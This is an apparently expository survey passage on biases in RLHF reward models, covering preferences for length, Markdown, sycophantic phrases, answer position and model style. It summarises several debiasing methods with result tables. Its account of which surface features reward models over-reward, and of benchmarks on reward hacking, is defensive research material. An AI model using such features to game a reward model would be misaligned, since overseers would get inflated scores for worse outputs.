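| Split | Which response has the more elaborate style? |
|---|---|
| Easy | The better one |
| Normal | Neither, because both have the same style |
| Hard | The worse one |

A reward model that favours length or Markdown scores well on Easy and badly on Hard, so the Hard split is a challenge set for these two biases. Correcting them should lower the Easy score somewhat, because the model loses a cue that helped it there. The Normal split shows whether the model can still judge content.

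### Labelling the bias in every pair

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* introduces DIR, which needs a bias label for every training pair. For length, the label records whether the preferred response is longer or shorter than the other. A small classifier tries to predict the label from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The reward model learns to predict human preferences while making the label harder to recover. The penalty estimates mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

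*penalty = mean of log q(b_i | h_i) − mean of log q(b_j | h_i)*.

Here *h_i* is the difference in representations for pair *i*, *b_i* is the pair's bias label, and *q* is the classifier's probability. The second mean combines every representation in the batch with every label. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.90, the penalty is 1.10. It falls to zero if the classifier can only guess. The loss printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would reward the model for encoding the bias.

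To test sycophancy, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in a preference dataset. In the two settings below, 70% of the planted phrases were in preferred responses. They then added the phrase to the worse response in each test pair and measured how often the reward model still chose the better one.

| Training method | 40% of the data contaminated | 80% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
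| Ordinary | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| InfoRM | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| DIR | 88.6% | 86.2% |

InfoRM compresses the reward model's representation without bias labels, yet it achieved most of DIR's improvement. With 20% contamination, it did slightly better than DIR. DIR's labels were perfect because the researchers had planted the sycophantic phrase themselves. Real sycophancy takes many forms, and someone would have to recognise it before labelling it.

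The format test of DIR used training data with added pairs of otherwise identical responses, in which the preferred one used bold type or a list. These pairs made up only about 2% of the data, but an ordinary reward model trained on it preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the added pairs worked as well on this measure, but that requires knowing which pairs to delete.

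The researchers also corrected length and sycophancy together, with a separate classifier and penalty for each. The table shows the results with 40% contamination.

| Biases penalised | RM-Bench Hard | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy when the worse response flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 0.48 | 82.6% |
| Length | 44.3% | 0.42 | not reported |
| Sycophancy | not reported | not reported | 88.6% |
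| Both | 46.9% | 0.44 | 84.4% |

Each correction was weaker in combination than alone, but together they still reduced both biases. With 80% contamination, adding the length penalty lowered accuracy on flattering responses by only 1.1 points. Combining corrections worked better here than it did for the product of experts with three bias-only models on MNLI, though both biases here had exact labels.

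### Finding style features from contrasting responses

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a trained reward model without retraining it or labelling its training data. A person names a style, and a language model writes examples with and without it. For Markdown, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses, each pair with the same wording but one response formatted and the other plain.

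The method then looks for the style inside the reward model with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Other researchers had already released sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features per layer. SteerRM measures how much more active each feature is on the Markdown version of a response. A feature's score is its average increase divided by a measure of how much the increase varies between pairs, so a high score means the feature responds strongly and consistently to Markdown. One high-scoring feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Whenever the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero.

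The researchers also tried a simpler correction, which subtracts the average difference between activations for Markdown and plain text. The table shows results averaged over six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | All of RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.1% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |

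SteerRM gained 7.3 points on Hard and lost 5.1 on Easy, while the Normal score changed little. Simple subtraction did best on Hard but ruined the reward models. It reversed the bias in two of the six, which scored about 20% on Easy and 81% on Hard. A high Hard score alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model is good, just as a high score on the non-entailed half of HANS didn't show that an NLI model was good.

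The comparison by Sun and colleagues doesn't fully establish their conclusion that the sparse features are necessary, because the simple method subtracts the same vector from every response at several layers, even if the response contains no Markdown. The length correction by Fein and colleagues removes only the part of each response's final representation that lies along the bias direction, and it lowered general accuracy by less than a point.

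SteerRM also worked for politeness, once the researchers had made pairs that differed in politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to incorrect responses lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%. The choice of examples also affects the gain. Features found from the 500 synthetic Markdown pairs raised the same model's Hard score by 9.2 points, compared with 13.2 for features found from RM-Bench's own responses, though part of the larger gain may come from a closer match to the test.

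Features found in one reward model can also be a poor fit for another. Applying one model's Markdown features to the Tulu 3 reward model raised its Hard score from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its Easy score from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall score by 6.5 points. The paper suggests that Tulu 3 also used some of these features to judge clarity and structure.

### Answer position and model style

Fein and colleagues looked for biases in five reward models and reported two that nobody had previously characterised in such models. One is a preference for answers in certain positions. Language models often have this bias, so the researchers tested reward models for it by moving the correct answer to a multiple-choice question through positions A to D and measuring accuracy at each. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 percentage points, depending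 on the reward model and dataset. The older DeBERTa model favoured the last option, whereas the four newer models favoured the first option over the last.

The other bias concerns model style: reward models score a response differently if it resembles the writing of a particular language model. To measure resemblance, the researchers computed the log-probability per byte, *s_m*, that language model *m* assigns to a response. Some responses are probable under every model, so they subtracted the median for nine other models:

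*Δs_m = s_m − median of the other models' s*.

A positive value means the response is unusually typical of model *m*. The researchers calculated this value for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 responses, then correlated it with the reward. The strength of the correlation averaged only about 0.1 for each reward model but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They estimate that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

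This is weaker evidence than the position test, which changes only the order of the options. A response that is typical of a capable language model may also be better, and a correlation can't distinguish a preference for typical responses from a preference for better ones. The researchers had to suspect each bias before they could design a test for it, and neither was found through an open-ended search. Position bias was already known from other language models, and earlier work had found that reward models rank responses from their own model family slightly higher.

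### When removing one direction fails

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues used the same procedure as for length, this time computing the direction from responses with and without the feature in question. If *p* is that direction, scaled to length 1, a response's representation *h* becomes

*h_new = h − (p · h) p*.

This worked well for expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models scored it above an incorrect answer 22.6 points less often than when it was stated directly. After the correction, the average penalty was close to zero. For position, the researchers removed several directions, one for each place in the list. On mathematics questions, this reduced DeBERTa's standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but one of the newer models showed no improvement.

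It failed for sycophancy. The user's message suggested an answer, and the researchers measured how often the reward model favoured a response that agreed with it. The table gives results on one dataset, BigBench, before and after removing the direction for agreement. The middle column covers questions the reward model gets right without a suggestion, and the last column covers those it gets wrong.

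| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Accepts a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |

The correction reduced harmful agreement in all three models, but it also removed most of the benefit of a correct suggestion. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, and the direction for agreement encodes that evidence as well as the bias. In the length experiment, wordiness was not evidence that a mathematics answer was correct, so removing it did little harm.

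Model style is also difficult to correct, because the signal is mixed with content and can depend on the prompt in many ways. Fein and colleagues therefore call sycophancy and model style "high-complexity" biases, and length, uncertainty and position "low-complexity" ones. These categories mainly describe how well a linear correction worked, so someone who finds a new bias would have to try the correction to classify it, and would first need contrasting examples to compute the direction.

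### Generating explanations and testing them

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, come closer to an open-ended search. They train a language model, the explainer, to describe in plain words why a reward model scored one response above another. GPT-4o writes the first explanations, and the explainer learns to imitate them. It then proposes several explanations for each new pair, and another language model tests them by editing the responses:

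1. It adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response. The reward should rise.
2. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response. The reward should fall.

In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation for the reward model's scores is that it favours a direct answer before any context. Starting the weaker response with "No—cattle cannot fly" raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the better response lowered its reward from 7.06 to 5.75. Both results support the explanation, but the preference it describes is reasonable and not a bias.

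The researchers train the explainer further to prefer explanations that pass both tests. For one reward model, this raised the share passing both from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. About 25% would pass if the edits moved rewards up or down at random. More than half of the best explainer's proposals still fail, so the filtering is important.

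To find biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 response pairs. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining explanations into six suspected biases:

- padding the response with repetition
- formal or prestigious language
- repeating the user's own context
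- extending the answer beyond the question
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as a confidence range

To correct them, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses from an existing preference dataset to include one of the six behaviours. A second check kept only pairs in which the preferred response was still better and lacked the behaviour. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 pairs remained, and the researchers fine-tuned the reward model on these counterexamples and an equal number of ordinary pairs. They did the same for two other reward models. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. Each cell gives accuracy before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary pairs, and after fine-tuning on the mixture.

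| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 62.6 → 65.1 → 70.4 | 58.6 → 59.4 → 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 → 76.2 → 78.7 | 69.0 → 70.1 → 74.5 | 63.5 → 61.6 → 62.2 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 → 77.6 → 78.0 | 75.8 → 76.4 → 76.6 | 70.7 → 71.5 → 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, at least for the first two reward models. The strongest model, Skywork, gained about a point or less on either benchmark.

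Known biases also influenced the search. The prompt that asked GPT-4o for the first explanations gave examples of possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, redundancy, "prestige language" and confidence. Three of the six discoveries closely match that list. The prompt had no direct counterpart to extending the answer beyond the question or giving precise uncertainty, so these are stronger candidates for real discoveries. About a fifth of the explainer's training pairs also came from datasets built around known forms of reward hacking. Human preferences and the judgement of GPT models then determined which explanations counted as biases.

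### Specifying the fault through a benchmark

Wang and colleagues describe the result they want in terms of benchmark scores, and an algorithm works out how to reweight the training data. They call this patterning. They first train an ordinary reward model, then sample many slightly different versions of its parameters, favouring versions that still fit the training data. Across these versions, they measure how the loss on each training pair varies with the loss on each RM-Bench split. The resulting quantity is the pair's susceptibility:

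*χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)*,

where φ is the loss on a split, ℓ is the loss on the training pair and *L* is the average training loss. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that split.

The goal is to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. Suppose the data has only two kinds of pair. Adding one unit of weight to the first kind, where the longer response won, changes the Easy loss by −1 and the Hard loss by +1. Adding one unit to the second kind, where content decided the preference, changes both losses by −1. To change the Easy loss by +1 and the Hard loss by −1, the algorithm would lower the weight of the first kind by one unit and leave the second unchanged. A real dataset has far more pairs than splits, so many sets of weights would reach the target. The algorithm uses a pseudo-inverse to select the set with the smallest overall change. The researchers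 then retrain the reward model with the new weights.

The test used a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B, with five runs per setting. The simpler target used three losses, one per split, and the more detailed one used fifteen, one per split for each of five prompt categories.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | All of RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
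| Three-loss target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the simpler target, the model gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy. The detailed target gave a better overall RM-Bench score but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. Both versions scored lower than ordinary training on RewardBench 2, which is the more independent check because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main score.

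Each weight belongs to a specific training pair, so people can inspect it. The simpler target badly damaged the model's judgement on safety prompts that deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation. This finding led them to the fifteen-loss target. The weights also transferred to Gemma 2 2B and 27B, and partly to Llama 3.1 8B.

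The algorithm doesn't need length or Markdown specified as the source of bias, but the benchmark's Easy and Hard splits are defined by those features, so both biases had already been identified. Patterning could target any bias that a benchmark measures, but no such benchmark exists for an unknown bias.

### Inferring the bias from disagreement between people

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables underlie each prompt and response, and that some are genuine reasons for a preference while others are spurious. They ask when it is mathematically possible to recover the genuine variables. Their method estimates these variables, then trains the reward model on them alone.

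In the first case, someone supplies a surrogate for the bias, such as response length. The theorem requires the surrogate to affect the spurious variables strongly enough that the probability of any event involving them changes with the surrogate's value. The method can then recover all the information in the genuine variables, though possibly in a different form.

The definition of "genuine" covers only variables that are statistically independent of the surrogate. Detailed answers tend to be longer, so if length were the surrogate, useful detail would count as spurious. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish how much of the preference for length is legitimate.

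In the second case, nobody names the bias, and the method compares the preferences of several labelers. Suppose one person's judgements depend on variables 1 to 4 and another's on variables 3 to 5. They share variables 3 and 4, which the method treats as genuine. The proof assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the variables they use, plus noise. The hidden variables and the weights must also vary enough for the method to separate them. Two further conditions concern the labelers themselves:

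- Every labeler takes all the genuine variables into account.
- No spurious variable influences every labeler.

The second condition is doubtful for length, the best-known bias. If every labeler leans even slightly towards longer responses, length belongs to the shared set, and the method keeps it. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor that everyone uses would be indistinguishable from a genuine one, as the planted phrase in SNLI was from real evidence within the training data. Disagreement between labelers can therefore replace a description of the bias only where people don't all share it. The paper's practical method and experiments cover only the first case, in which someone has already supplied the surrogate.
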